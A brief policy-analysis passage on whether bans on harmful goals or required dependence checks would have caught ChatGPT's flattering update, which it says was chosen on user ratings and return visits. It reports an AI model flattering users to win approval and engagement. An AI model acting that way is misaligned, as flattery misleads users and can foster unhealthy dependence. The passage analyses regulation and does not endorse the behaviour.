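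A ban on harmful goals would probably not have stopped ChatGPT's flattering update, because OpenAI chose that model based on user ratings and return visits and is not known to have aimed to make users dependent. A requirement that companies check for dependence could apply here, but it would rely on the company's own measurements, which a regulator could verify only with access to the test results.
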